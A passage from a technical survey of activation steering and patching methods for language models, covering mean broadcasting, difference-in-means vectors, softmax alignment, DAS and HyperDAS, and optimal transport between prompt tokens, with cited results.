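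| Both | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{1}{m_k}\sum_j h_{k,j}$ | Between tokens and between prompts |

An experimenter can broadcast any of these vectors, but only an average over tokens gives the matrix with $1/m$ in every entry. CAA averages over prompts, using the activation at the last token. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) also averages over prompts, using the last token before the model's answer begins.

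Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, average over both tokens and texts. They study prompts that give worked examples in English and then ask a question in another language, which models handle less well than prompts in one language. To get a vector for German, for example, they run the model on matching English and German texts and average the states over all tokens of each text. They then subtract the English average from the German one and average these differences over many text pairs.

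Averaging within each text before averaging across texts gives every text the same weight. Pooling all tokens from a 10-token text and a 90-token text instead gives the longer text nine times as much weight.

An average over prompts is useful only if the chosen position has the same role in each prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the state at the last prompt token changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The average change over many lists worked as a steering vector for "the second fact instead of the first". On new lists of four facts, adding such a vector a single time made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same norm almost never did.

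When the two facts came in the opposite order, however, the same switch from Alice to Bob produced a vector pointing in nearly the opposite direction, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 in the three models. If the two vectors have equal length, an experimenter who shuffled the facts as a precaution and averaged over both orders would keep only 19%, 30% and 27% of that length.

### Difference-in-means

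The commonest steering vector made from averages is the difference-in-means vector. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines it for a set of prompts $D_+$ that show a property and a set $D_-$ that do not:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p).$$

Here $a(p)$ is a single vector for prompt $p$, either the state at one token or an average over tokens. Since each prompt contributes one vector, the positive and negative prompts don't have to match token by token, and the two sets can differ in size. When the prompts come in pairs, the result equals the average difference within pairs.

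If there is no natural negative set, a common substitute is to subtract the average of the whole dataset. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the averages of prompts with and without the property, and let $q$ be the share that have it. Then

$$\mu_+ - \big(q\mu_+ + (1-q)\mu_-\big) = (1-q)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The vector keeps its direction but changes in length. If half the prompts have the property, the vector is half as long, so the experimenter has to double the coefficient to get the same effect.

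Prompt length can still affect the vector when $a(p)$ is an average over tokens. With "The film was good" and "The film was not at all good", position-by-position subtraction cancelled the three opening words. Averaging weights each opening word's state by 1/4 in the first prompt and 1/7 in the second, so 3/28 of each state remains in the difference. If the negative prompts in a dataset are consistently longer than the positive ones, averaging over more pairs doesn't remove this remainder.

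### When a single shift is enough

Mean broadcasting is exact when a property shifts the state at every position by the same vector. If $s_j^{+} = s_j^{-} + v$ for every token $j$, the average difference is $v$, and adding $v$ at each position of a new prompt gives the states the model would have had with the property.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, separate this into two assumptions, that the shift has the same direction at every token and that it has the same strength. To test the second, they compared steering with the effect of an ordinary instruction. They ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt that told it to be sycophantic and once after the same prompt without that instruction, then took the difference between the states at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction changed the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others,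 and they saw similar patterns for other traits and models.

They then trained steering methods to imitate the effect of instructions. One kind added the same vector at every token, while the other calculated a separate strength for each token from that token's state. The table gives average scores for how strongly responses showed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), with steering strength set so that an AI judge rated every method's responses equally coherent.

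| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 46.1 | 74.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 79.3 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token, one layer | 91.1 | 83.3 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Trained vectors, strength varies by token, all layers | 98.6 | 96.8 |

Varying the strength clearly helps when steering one layer but makes almost no difference when steering all of them. So the assumption of equal strength is false, but breaking it may do little harm. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to later layers moving the added information to where it belongs. In their single-layer experiments, at the layer of the intervention, the steered states were further from the instructed states than the unsteered ones were, but in later layers they were closer.

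Some behaviours seem to need more precise placement. Phi-3-mini followed 11.9% of format instructions without steering and 11.6% with a trained constant vector at one layer. The version with varying strength reached 62.8%. Both methods used a fixed coefficient of 1, so the constant vector may have been too weak.

The shift can also differ between prompts. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, point out that a difference in means is the right map between two groups of activations only if the groups differ in location but not in shape. If half the prompts need a shift of (2, 0) and the other half need (0, 2), the average shift of (1, 1) is wrong for both. The researchers found clusters that could cause this problem in the last-token states of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, so they use a transport map between clusters. Some other transport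 methods average over each prompt's tokens first, so they lose the same token information as mean broadcasting.

### What the average discards

If a property appears at only one of a prompt's $m$ tokens, the average contains $v/m$. In a 50-token prompt, that is 2% of the original shift, mixed with whatever the other 49 states contain. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes the same dilution in models that represent a long text as one averaged vector.

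The choice of token can matter even among a few neighbours. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, extracted vectors for 512 concepts from Llama-3.1-8B at each of four tokens that end every chat prompt. Steering succeeded for 61.3% of concepts with vectors from the marker that opens the assistant's header, 26.6% with vectors from the word "assistant", 49.3% with vectors from the marker that closes the header, and 39.9% with vectors from a line break.

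The best token also depended on the concept. For fears, the opening marker worked in 74.5% of cases and the closing marker in 10.3%, but for moods the opening marker worked in 72.5% and the closing marker in 99.0%. A plain average would weight all four tokens equally for every concept. When Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose a token for each layer, based on how strongly it attended to the text that introduced the concept, success rose to 78.2%.

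Averaging also discards token order. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) notes that "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" have identical averages if each word has a fixed vector. The states inside a language model depend on context, so their averages usually differ somewhat. But the average may still not show who chased whom, even if every state contains its word's role.

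A simplified example using only the two nouns in "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" shows why. The first entry of each noun's state stands for "lawyer", the second for "author", and the third for the role, with 1 for the person who saves and −1 for the person saved.

| Sentence | State at "lawyer" | State at "author" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
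| The author saved the lawyer | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Each state shows who did what, but the averages are identical. This happens whenever a state is the sum of a word part and a role part, because both sentences contain the same words and roles, paired differently. The difference between the averages is zero, so an experimenter cannot use it to steer the model from one meaning to the other. In a real model the averages would be nearly, but not exactly, equal, because some of the information about the pairing is not a simple sum.

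In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested sentences like these on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared 94 sentences with passive versions that kept the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and with active versions that swapped them. The overall similarity of the representations followed grammar rather than who did what. Averages over tokens gave qualitatively the same result as the single token used in the main analysis, so switching to the last token is not an easy remedy. Some attention heads reliably distinguished the roles, which suggests that the information exists in the models but makes up a small part of the state.

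### Replacing states and adding to them

Averaging loses the differences between tokens, which matters most when the average replaces the target's states. If it replaces the residual stream at every target position, the next layer receives the same vector everywhere. Attention then takes a weighted average of identical values, so it returns the same result at every position whatever the weights. The feed-forward part also returns the same result everywhere, so the states stay identical through all remaining layers of a standard transformer. The model's prediction for the next token therefore depends only on the source average, not on the target prompt or even its length.

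Adding a vector avoids this. If every target state becomes $t_i + \alpha d$, the difference between any two of them is still $t_i - t_k$. In the toy case, the average target state is about (0.53, 0.47), so moving it to the source average takes a shift of (0.47, 0.53):

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1) |
| After replacement | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
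| After adding the shift | (1.47, 0.53) | (1.07, 0.93) | (0.47, 1.53) |

The last two rows have the same average, but only the last preserves the differences between tokens. These differences can still become too small to use. Each layer rescales a state before reading it, so if the added vector is very large, the rescaled states all point in nearly the same direction.

### The dose grows with length

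Adding the same vector at all $n$ target positions changes the activations by a total of $n\,\alpha\,\lVert v \rVert$. A coefficient $\alpha$ that works on a 10-token prompt therefore produces 100 times the total change on a 1,000-token prompt.

The effect on later tokens does not grow in proportion, because attention weights sum to 1. Write $w_k$ for the weight that a later token gives to position $k$, and $V$ for the matrix that an attention head applies to the states it reads. If the weights stay the same and we ignore rescaling, the head's output is

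$$\sum_k w_k V t_k \;+\; \alpha \Big(\sum_{k\ \text{steered}} w_k\Big) V v.$$

The second term depends on the share of attention that goes to steered positions. When every position is steered, this share is 1 regardless of prompt length, so a longer prompt does not make the steering effect stronger within a single attention step.

The effect can still build up across layers and tokens, as Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) explain in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. When an experimenter steers every token, each one receives the vector directly in addition to what it reads from earlier steered tokens. They call this "oversteering" and avoid it by editing the KV cache once, after the model has read the prompt. *VERS* (2026) cites work in which editing the state at every token made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

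Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, report how strong a difference-in-means vector had to be before most outputs became corrupted:

| Where they added the vector | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

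Steering the whole prompt lowered the breaking point by a factor of 10 to 16. The total number of steered tokens doesn't explain the whole table, however, because steering all the output tokens, up to 32 of them, was no more destructive than steering one prompt token. The share of attention that goes to steered states may explain this better. When the whole prompt is steered, the first output tokens attend almost entirely to steered states, whereas steering only the output leaves the prompt unsteered. The numbers are rough limits chosen by trial, and the experiment did not compare short prompts with long ones, so it is only indirect evidence about length.

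One way to limit the total amount of steering is to vary its strength along the text. *ILRR* (2026) does this for masked diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The method averages the longer text's vectors in equal blocks so that their number matches the reference text's, then applies the steering in a wave that ranges from full strength to almost none. Another way is to steer only a few positions. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering for longer gave modestly more control but reduced the model's general ability more.

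### Which tokens to average

Recent studies differ in which tokens they use to extract a vector. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes one vector from the average over the prompt, one from the average over the response and one from the last prompt token, and uses the response average in its experiments. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a single token, the closing bracket after a multiple-choice answer. Its first attempts took the token at a fixed index and often picked up padding or an end-of-text marker instead. An average over the whole text is less sensitive to an error of one or two positions.

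Kirtane and Huang measured the difference on mathematics problems in 12 languages, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 61.01% |
| Average over all tokens | 65.87% |
| Last token only | 59.92% |
| Random, same length as the averaged vector | 62.43% |

The last-token vectors did worse than random ones, so they probably contained little useful information about the language. Kirtane and Huang suggest that the last token often reflects punctuation or its position in the text. The random vectors also account for about 1.4 of the 4.9 points of improvement from averaging.

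Two other comparisons favour averaging. *EPSVec* (2026) steers a model to write artificial film reviews that resemble a private collection. The reviews scored 72.3 for resemblance to real ones when the vector was averaged over all tokens, and 66.5 when it came from the last token. At the same privacy setting, however, a classifier did slightly better with the last-token version. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), vectors for personal values worked best when they came from all response tokens, rather than from the first, middle or final five. The study concludes that information about values is spread across the response. This is plausible, but averaging over more tokens also reduces noise, which could produce the same result.

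*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares sentences rather than steering models, and reports a weaker signal from the last token in informal tests. It also tries concatenating the states of the last few tokens into one long vector. This preserves their order but requires the same number of tokens from every sentence, so the shortest sentence limits the number to six in one dataset and three in the other.

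Averaging seems to work best for properties of a whole text, such as its language or style. Zhou's vectors and those of Davarmanesh and colleagues concern information that is concentrated at particular tokens, so averaging would dilute it.

Where to add the vector is a separate choice from which tokens to extract it from. Kirtane and Huang got 64.78% accuracy when they added their averaged vectors to the English examples, 63.89% when they added them to the question, 63.69% for the whole prompt, and 63.19% for the single token between the examples and the question. These scores are too close to rank with confidence, but all were higher than without steering, and adding the vector at one token gave most of the benefit of adding it everywhere.

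## Attention-based alignment: each position takes a weighted mix

Mean broadcasting gives every target position the same vector. Attention-based alignment also gives each position a weighted average of the source states, but it works out the weights separately for each position by comparing the states themselves. The simplest version needs no training. The experimenter scores the similarity of every target state to every source state, turns each target token's scores into weights with a softmax, and mixes the source states with those weights. The weight of source token $j$ at target position $i$ is

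$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(t_i, s_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \exp\big(\text{sim}(t_i, s_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

The softmax makes every weight positive and every row sum to 1. The similarity is usually a dot product or a cosine (the dot product divided by both norms). The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best match. A model's own attention layers use almost the same formula, but they compare queries with keys and mix values, which are all learned transformations of the states.

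With dot products and a temperature of 1, the toy case gives:

| Target state | Scores for the two source states | Weights | Transferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | (1.76, 0.24) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.60 and 0.40 | (1.20, 0.80) |
| (0, 1) | 0 and 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 | (0.24, 1.76) |

Resampling by index matched the direction of the two end states exactly but produced (1, 1) at the middle position. The softmax gets the middle direction almost exactly right but mixes a little of the wrong source state into the two ends.

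The good match in the middle is partly luck, because dot products depend on the vectors' norms. If both source states had twice the norm, the scores would double and the middle weights would be 0.69 and 0.31. Norms often grow from layer to layer, so a temperature that blends states at one layer may effectively copy a single state at another.

### What the temperature does

At a very low temperature, almost all the weight in a row goes to the best match, so the method copies the nearest source state. At a very high temperature, every weight approaches $1/m$, which is mean broadcasting. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) describes both limits for the softmax in general. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) treats attention as a lookup in a memory of stored vectors and describes the range in between, where the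 lookup averages over fewer vectors as the temperature falls.

| Weight on the first source state | Target token 1 | Target token 2 | Target token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Temperature 10 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

No single temperature suits every pair of prompts. One reason is that the right value depends on how much the source states resemble each other. For stored vectors that all have norm $\lVert x \rVert$ and the same angle $\theta$ between every pair, *Exploring the Temperature-Dependent Phase Transition in Modern Hopfield Networks* (2023) derives an effective inverse temperature of

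$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\lVert x \rVert^2\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

If the cosine between the states rises from 0 to 0.9, the temperature has to be ten times lower to give equally sharp weights. High cosines are common in practice. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites several findings that token states lie in a narrow cone and are similar even when their content is unrelated.

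Subtracting the average target state before taking dot products can help, because a component shared by all the target states raises the scores of the same source tokens in every row, which pushes all the target positions towards the same match. Subtracting the average source state doesn't help, because it shifts every score in a row by the same amount, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

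Longer source prompts also flatten the weights. Suppose one source token has a cosine similarity of 1 with the target token and the others have a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 1, the matching token gets 23% of the weight if the source has 10 tokens, but only 2.7% if it has 100. At a temperature of 0.1, it gets 99.6% even among 100 tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) argues for adapting the temperature because lowering it always concentrates the weights.

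### What similarity matches

Matching positions by similarity can avoid some errors that position rules make. Lining up "The film was good" and "The film was not at all good" from the front meant subtracting the activation at "not" from the activation at "good". A similarity score would probably match each word of the short sentence with the same word in the long one, so the parts of the activations that depend on the word would mostly cancel.

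But the same matching would leave "not", "at" and "all" unused, because nothing makes every source token contribute. If an experimenter wanted to transfer the negation from the long sentence to the short one, the state at "not" would supply almost nothing, and the transfer would depend on how much the state at "good" had already picked up from "not" through attention. A softmax fixes the total weight each target position receives, which is half a step of Sinkhorn's algorithm, an optimal-transport method that also fixes the total weight each source token contributes.

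Similarity may also track the wrong property. In this example, the source is "The lawyer saved the author" and the target is "The author saved the lawyer". The states are the simplified ones from the discussion of averages, with one entry for each word and one for the role, but the word part now has size $w$. The target state at "lawyer" is $(w, 0, -1)$. Its dot product is $w^2 - 1$ with the source state at "lawyer", $(w, 0, 1)$, and 1 with the source state at "author", $(0, w, -1)$.

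If $w = 1$, the best match is "author", a different word in the same role, so a low-temperature patch at this one position would replace the lawyer with the author. If $w = 2$, the best match is "lawyer", the same word in the opposite role, so the patch would turn the lawyer into the rescuer. In real models, matches will probably follow the word more often than the role, since Denning and colleagues found that overall similarity was a poor indicator of who did what. Similarity may also be unreliable for matching, because Kumar and Ahuja found that matching tokens by cosine in their jailbreak method worked no better than matching them at random.

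Matching by similarity can also make the measured effect of a patch hard to interpret. The most similar source state is roughly the one that changes the target least when it replaces the target's own state, so a weak effect may mean only that the matching left out the states in which the two prompts differed.

Untrained softmax transfer has worked in image generation. *Cross-Image Attention for Zero-Shot Appearance Transfer* (2023) applies the appearance of one image to the shapes in another, for example giving a giraffe the appearance of a zebra. In the image model's attention layers, the method compares the new image's queries with the zebra image's keys, then uses the resulting weights to mix the zebra image's values. It needs no labels matching regions of one animal to regions of the other.

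However, the matches are often wrong. *Q-Align* (Kim, Kweon et al., 2025) found that in 94 of 180 image pairs (52.2%), the method matched object with background or one part of the object with another. Adjusting a setting meant to emphasise relevant matches did not solve the problem. Comparing queries with queries, and rearranging the keys and values to fit, improved 65 of the 94 pairs. Changing what is compared can therefore help more than adjusting the sharpness of the softmax.

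### Learning which part of a state to copy

An experimenter who doesn't trust similarity can train an aligner on the results of patching instead. Most work of this kind builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. Because a complete state can carry more than the concept under study, DAS learns a small set of orthogonal directions, the rows of a matrix $R$, and copies only the part of the source state that lies along them:

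$$t \leftarrow t + R^{\top}(R s - R t).$$

Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts $R$ until the patched model gives the answer it should give if only that concept had changed. The training data must therefore include that answer for every pair of prompts.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the size of the subspace trainable too, by replacing all-or-nothing copying with weights between 0 and 1. Neither method chooses the token positions, so the experimenter has to search for them or set them by a rule.

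*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for how well such methods separate the attributes of one entity. For example, the target prompt might ask for Albert Einstein's field of study, while the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. Patching in Curie's field of study should change the answer from physics to chemistry, but patching in her birth year should leave it unchanged.

The cause score is the percentage of patches that change the answer, among those that should. The isolation score is the percentage that leave the answer unchanged, among those that should. The disentangle score is the average of the two. A patching method that never changes the answer scores 0 on cause and 100 on isolation, for an average of 50, so scores only slightly above 50 mean little. In the original tests on Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of DAS that trains on both goals together.

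### HyperDAS

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to choose both the token positions and the subspace. The hypernetwork takes a written description of the concept, such as "the country a city is in". Eight transformer blocks process the description, and each block also attends to the frozen model's states on both prompts. The output is a single vector $e$ that represents the concept in the context of these two prompts.

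This vector is the query for scoring pairs of tokens. For each pair, HyperDAS joins the target state and the source state at a chosen layer, projects the joined vector down to the size of one state, and computes an attention score between the result and $e$. Two states can get a high score without resembling each other, unlike in the untrained version.

Each target token also gets a score for staying as it is, based on its own state. This adds a "no intervention" column to the alignment matrix. If $A_{i0}$ is the weight in that column, each row still sums to 1 and the mixed state is

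$$r_i = A_{i0}\, t_i + \sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{ij}\, s_j.$$

Without the extra column, every target position would have to accept some source material, relevant or not.

HyperDAS then applies the DAS formula with $r_i$ in place of $s$, so it copies the mixture only within a subspace, which has 128 of the state's 4,096 dimensions. It adapts this subspace to the concept by computing a vector $v$ from $e$ and reflecting a shared set of directions $R'$:

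$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2\,v v^{\top}}{v^{\top} v}\right).$$

The reflection keeps the directions orthogonal to each other, so the result is always a valid DAS subspace.

The main training loss rewards the correct answer on RAVEL examples. A second loss, the sparsity loss, discourages one source token from supplying many target tokens. If $c_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$ is the total weight that source token $j$ supplies, then

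$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } c_j > 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The loss sets a soft upper limit on the column totals but no lower limit, so a source token can still go unused. Sun and colleagues apply it only in the second half of training and gradually increase its strength.

At test time, the method replaces the soft weights with one-to-one pairs. An entry becomes 1 if it is the largest in both its row and its column, and 0 otherwise. Target tokens without a partner keep their own states. In the toy case, the first and third target tokens keep their matches. The second target token has its largest weight, 0.60, on the first source token, but that source token has a larger weight, 0.88, with another target token. The second target token is therefore left unpaired, and its state stays at (0.6, 0.4).

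### Results on RAVEL

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama-3-8B against a baseline of multi-task DAS at a hand-picked position, the last token of the entity's name. They also trained a symmetric version of HyperDAS, which randomly swaps the order of the two states during pair scoring so that the network learns to treat source and target tokens alike.

| Method | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Disentangle, average of five domains |
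|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS, hand-picked position | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, asymmetric | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, asymmetric, one network for all domains | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network for all domains | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

The asymmetric version clearly beats the baseline, but better positions may account for only part of the gain. HyperDAS also adapts its subspace to each example and can patch several tokens at once, which it did in 53% of cases. Training HyperDAS for one epoch on a single attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training the baseline. None of the ablations changes only the choice of positions.

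The 53% figure is also hard to reconcile with the published scoring formula. Since the projection is linear, each score is the sum of one term for the target token and one for the source token. The source tokens would then have the same ranking for every target token, so the one-to-one rule could keep only one pair. The implementation presumably includes a step missing from the formula.

HyperDAS needs the learned subspace. When Sun and colleagues removed it and let HyperDAS copy complete states between city prompts, the cause score fell to 0.8, while the isolation score was 97.4. Copying a complete state transfers every attribute of a city at once, so the network apparently learned to do almost nothing. The symmetric version trained on all domains failed in the same way, with cause scores between 2.0 and 21.6.

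The symmetric version's average disentangle score was 8 points lower than the asymmetric version's. Nearly 7 of those points come from verbs, where the symmetric version scored 33 points lower. On cities and physical objects, it did slightly better.

### Soft weights can hide a bad alignment

In a comparison on occupations, Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS three times, with no sparsity loss, a suitable amount, and too much. All three reached a disentangle score of about 94% with soft weights, but only the one trained with a suitable amount still worked when one-to-one pairs replaced the soft weights.

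With no sparsity loss, the network sent the state of the last token in the source's subject to most of the target's tokens. This is close to broadcasting one vector, so it works without identifying where the target prompt holds the concept. With too much sparsity loss, the network blended all the source states with no interpretable pattern. A high score with soft weights therefore doesn't show that the large entries in the alignment matrix mark corresponding tokens.

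The source and target positions can also differ. For three-token city names, the asymmetric version took information from the last token of the source name in at least 95% of cases, but usually inserted it at the second-to-last token of the target name. Sun and colleagues argue that if a concept has a location, reading and changing it should involve the same place. However, a change at the second-to-last token can also affect the last one through attention, which may explain why the best positions for reading and writing differ.

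The chosen positions also depend on the layer. HyperDAS took information from the entity's name in the source prompt at all three layers that Sun and colleagues examined closely. In the target prompt, it chose erratic positions at layer 7, the entity's name at layer 15, and often JSON punctuation at layer 29. The choices at layer 29 may show where the model stores the information, but they may also arise because HyperDAS could not select any target token from the mention of the attribute onwards. This restriction usually ruled out the end of the prompt, where late-layer patches tend to work best.

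### Finding information or adding it

This restriction was meant to prevent a shortcut. Suppose the target prompt asks which country Vienna is in, the source prompt mentions Paris, and the concept is latitude, so the answer should stay Austria. A network that can read the word "country" in the target prompt can learn not to intervene when the question and the concept differ. It would then get a high isolation score without separating latitude from country inside the state. Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS learned this shortcut, so they hid that part of the prompt.

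The shortcut illustrates a more general worry that a trained aligner with enough freedom can learn to produce the right answer instead of finding where the model represents the concept. The experiment is then closer to steering than to interpretation. HyperDAS limits this freedom by copying only source states, only within a linear subspace, and, at test time, only between one-to-one pairs. Sun and colleagues also used different prompts for training and testing. These measures rule out the crudest shortcuts, but later work shows that even a linear subspace leaves room for misleading results.

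*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted alignment map can align any algorithm with any neural network. Finding such a map therefore doesn't show that the network implements the algorithm. In the paper's experiments, unrestricted maps were almost perfectly accurate even on networks with random weights.

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map on Pythia-1B that linked a direction separating male from female subjects with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. With this map, patching from a sentence about a woman made a plural verb more likely. This made it look as if the model used the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, a rule that a competent English model doesn't need.

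They found a similar link in a more plausible case, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Patching with the learned map changed Llama-3.1-8B's sums as expected, but removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model could evidently add without them. These maps were slightly more flexible than those of ordinary DAS, which had weaker effects on both tasks. But Sutter and colleagues prove that ordinary DAS can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

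Patching a trained subspace can have a larger effect than patching the complete state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how patching changed the relative probability of two answers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one DAS direction just before the output changed this probability three times as much as copying the complete state. For small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have shifted the relative probability in the opposite direction by about twice the effect of the complete copy.

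DAS is normally trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training favours directions that leave out this opposing part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the complete copy, most of the excess disappeared. HyperDAS is also trained with cross-entropy, so a strong effect from its subspace does not by itself show a cleaner match. Copying the complete state at the same positions gives an untrained baseline for comparison.

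Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether training selects pathways that a model doesn't normally use. They added hidden pathways to four language models, designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt. For the three kinds of pathway that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successful patches on a gendered-pronoun task relied mainly on the hidden pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the kind of pathway.

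In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches made with standard methods showed signs of a hidden pathway. This is reassuring, but the test would miss most pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, adding a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on hidden pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

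These studies trained the subspace and fixed the position in advance. HyperDAS also learns which positions to use, which gives it more freedom, so the same problems could be worse for it, but none of the experiments measured this.

### Successors without a table of pairs

Later methods have kept parts of HyperDAS but not its table of token pairs. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) adapts HyperDAS for steering. Its hypernetwork takes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", attends to the model's states on the target prompt, and produces one vector to add at every position.

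They measured success with a score from 0 to 2 that combines following the original prompt, following the steering instruction and writing fluently. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Instructions seen in training | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 |
| HyperSteer, instruction and target prompt's text | 0.547 | 0.480 |
| HyperSteer, instruction and target prompt's states | 0.742 | 0.608 |
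| Putting the instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 |

Access to the target prompt's states made a large difference, even though every position received the same vector. So for this kind of steering, fitting the vector to the target prompt can help without matching tokens. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues did not test whether choosing positions would help further.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, changed the training data instead. While DAS and HyperDAS need the correct answer for every patched pair, they specify only the possible answers and how a patch should change them, then read the expected answer from the model's output probabilities. Their method matched supervised alignment on a standard benchmark with the same amount of data and training, but it does not automate the search for token positions.

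A third approach uses the same response after both prompts and aligns only the response, so the prompts can differ by insertions or paraphrases. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) ran a model on one written response after two versions of a prompt, one of which included a suggested answer. They then trained a small network to edit the states from one run so that the model's next-token probabilities matched those of the other.

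Training the edits to match the other run's activations worked less well than training them to match the output probabilities. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, matching activations closed 20.4% of the gap between the two runs' predictions, while matching output probabilities closed 47.8%. For Gemma-4-E4B, matching activations could make the predictions worse than no edit.

Because the edits come from a trained network rather than another prompt, they could add information the model never used. Im and colleagues therefore use them to generate hypotheses, which they test with ordinary activation patching. The edits pointed to the wording of the question and to filler tokens such as line breaks, and patching the models' own states there confirmed that these positions carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence.

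## Optimal transport between the tokens of two prompts

A softmax over similarities fixes only how much each target position receives. Optimal transport also fixes how much each source token supplies.

*Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how workers can move piles of earth into holes with the least effort. Here the source tokens are the piles and the target tokens are the holes. Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 version of the problem allows one pile to fill several holes, which is necessary when the two prompts have different numbers of tokens.

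Nearly all published work on transport between token sequences concerns word alignment, translation or model training. It provides useful evidence about the effects of the method's settings, but only indirect evidence about patching and steering.

### The transport problem

The experimenter first gives each target token $i$ a mass $a_i$ and each source token $j$ a mass $b_j, with each set of masses adding up to 1. The simplest choice is equal masses, $1/n$ for each target token and $1/m$ for each source token. The experimenter also gives each pair of tokens a cost $C_{ij}$ that is low when the states $t_i$ and $s_j$ are similar.

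A coupling, or transport plan, is a table $P$ in which $P_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from source token $j$ to target token $i$. Each row must add up to the target token's mass and each column to the source token's mass. Optimal transport picks the cheapest such table:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} P_{ij} = a_i, \qquad \sum_{i} P_{ij} = b_j.$$

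A patch needs one vector per target token. Barycentric projection provides it by averaging the source states, weighted by the mass that each one sends:

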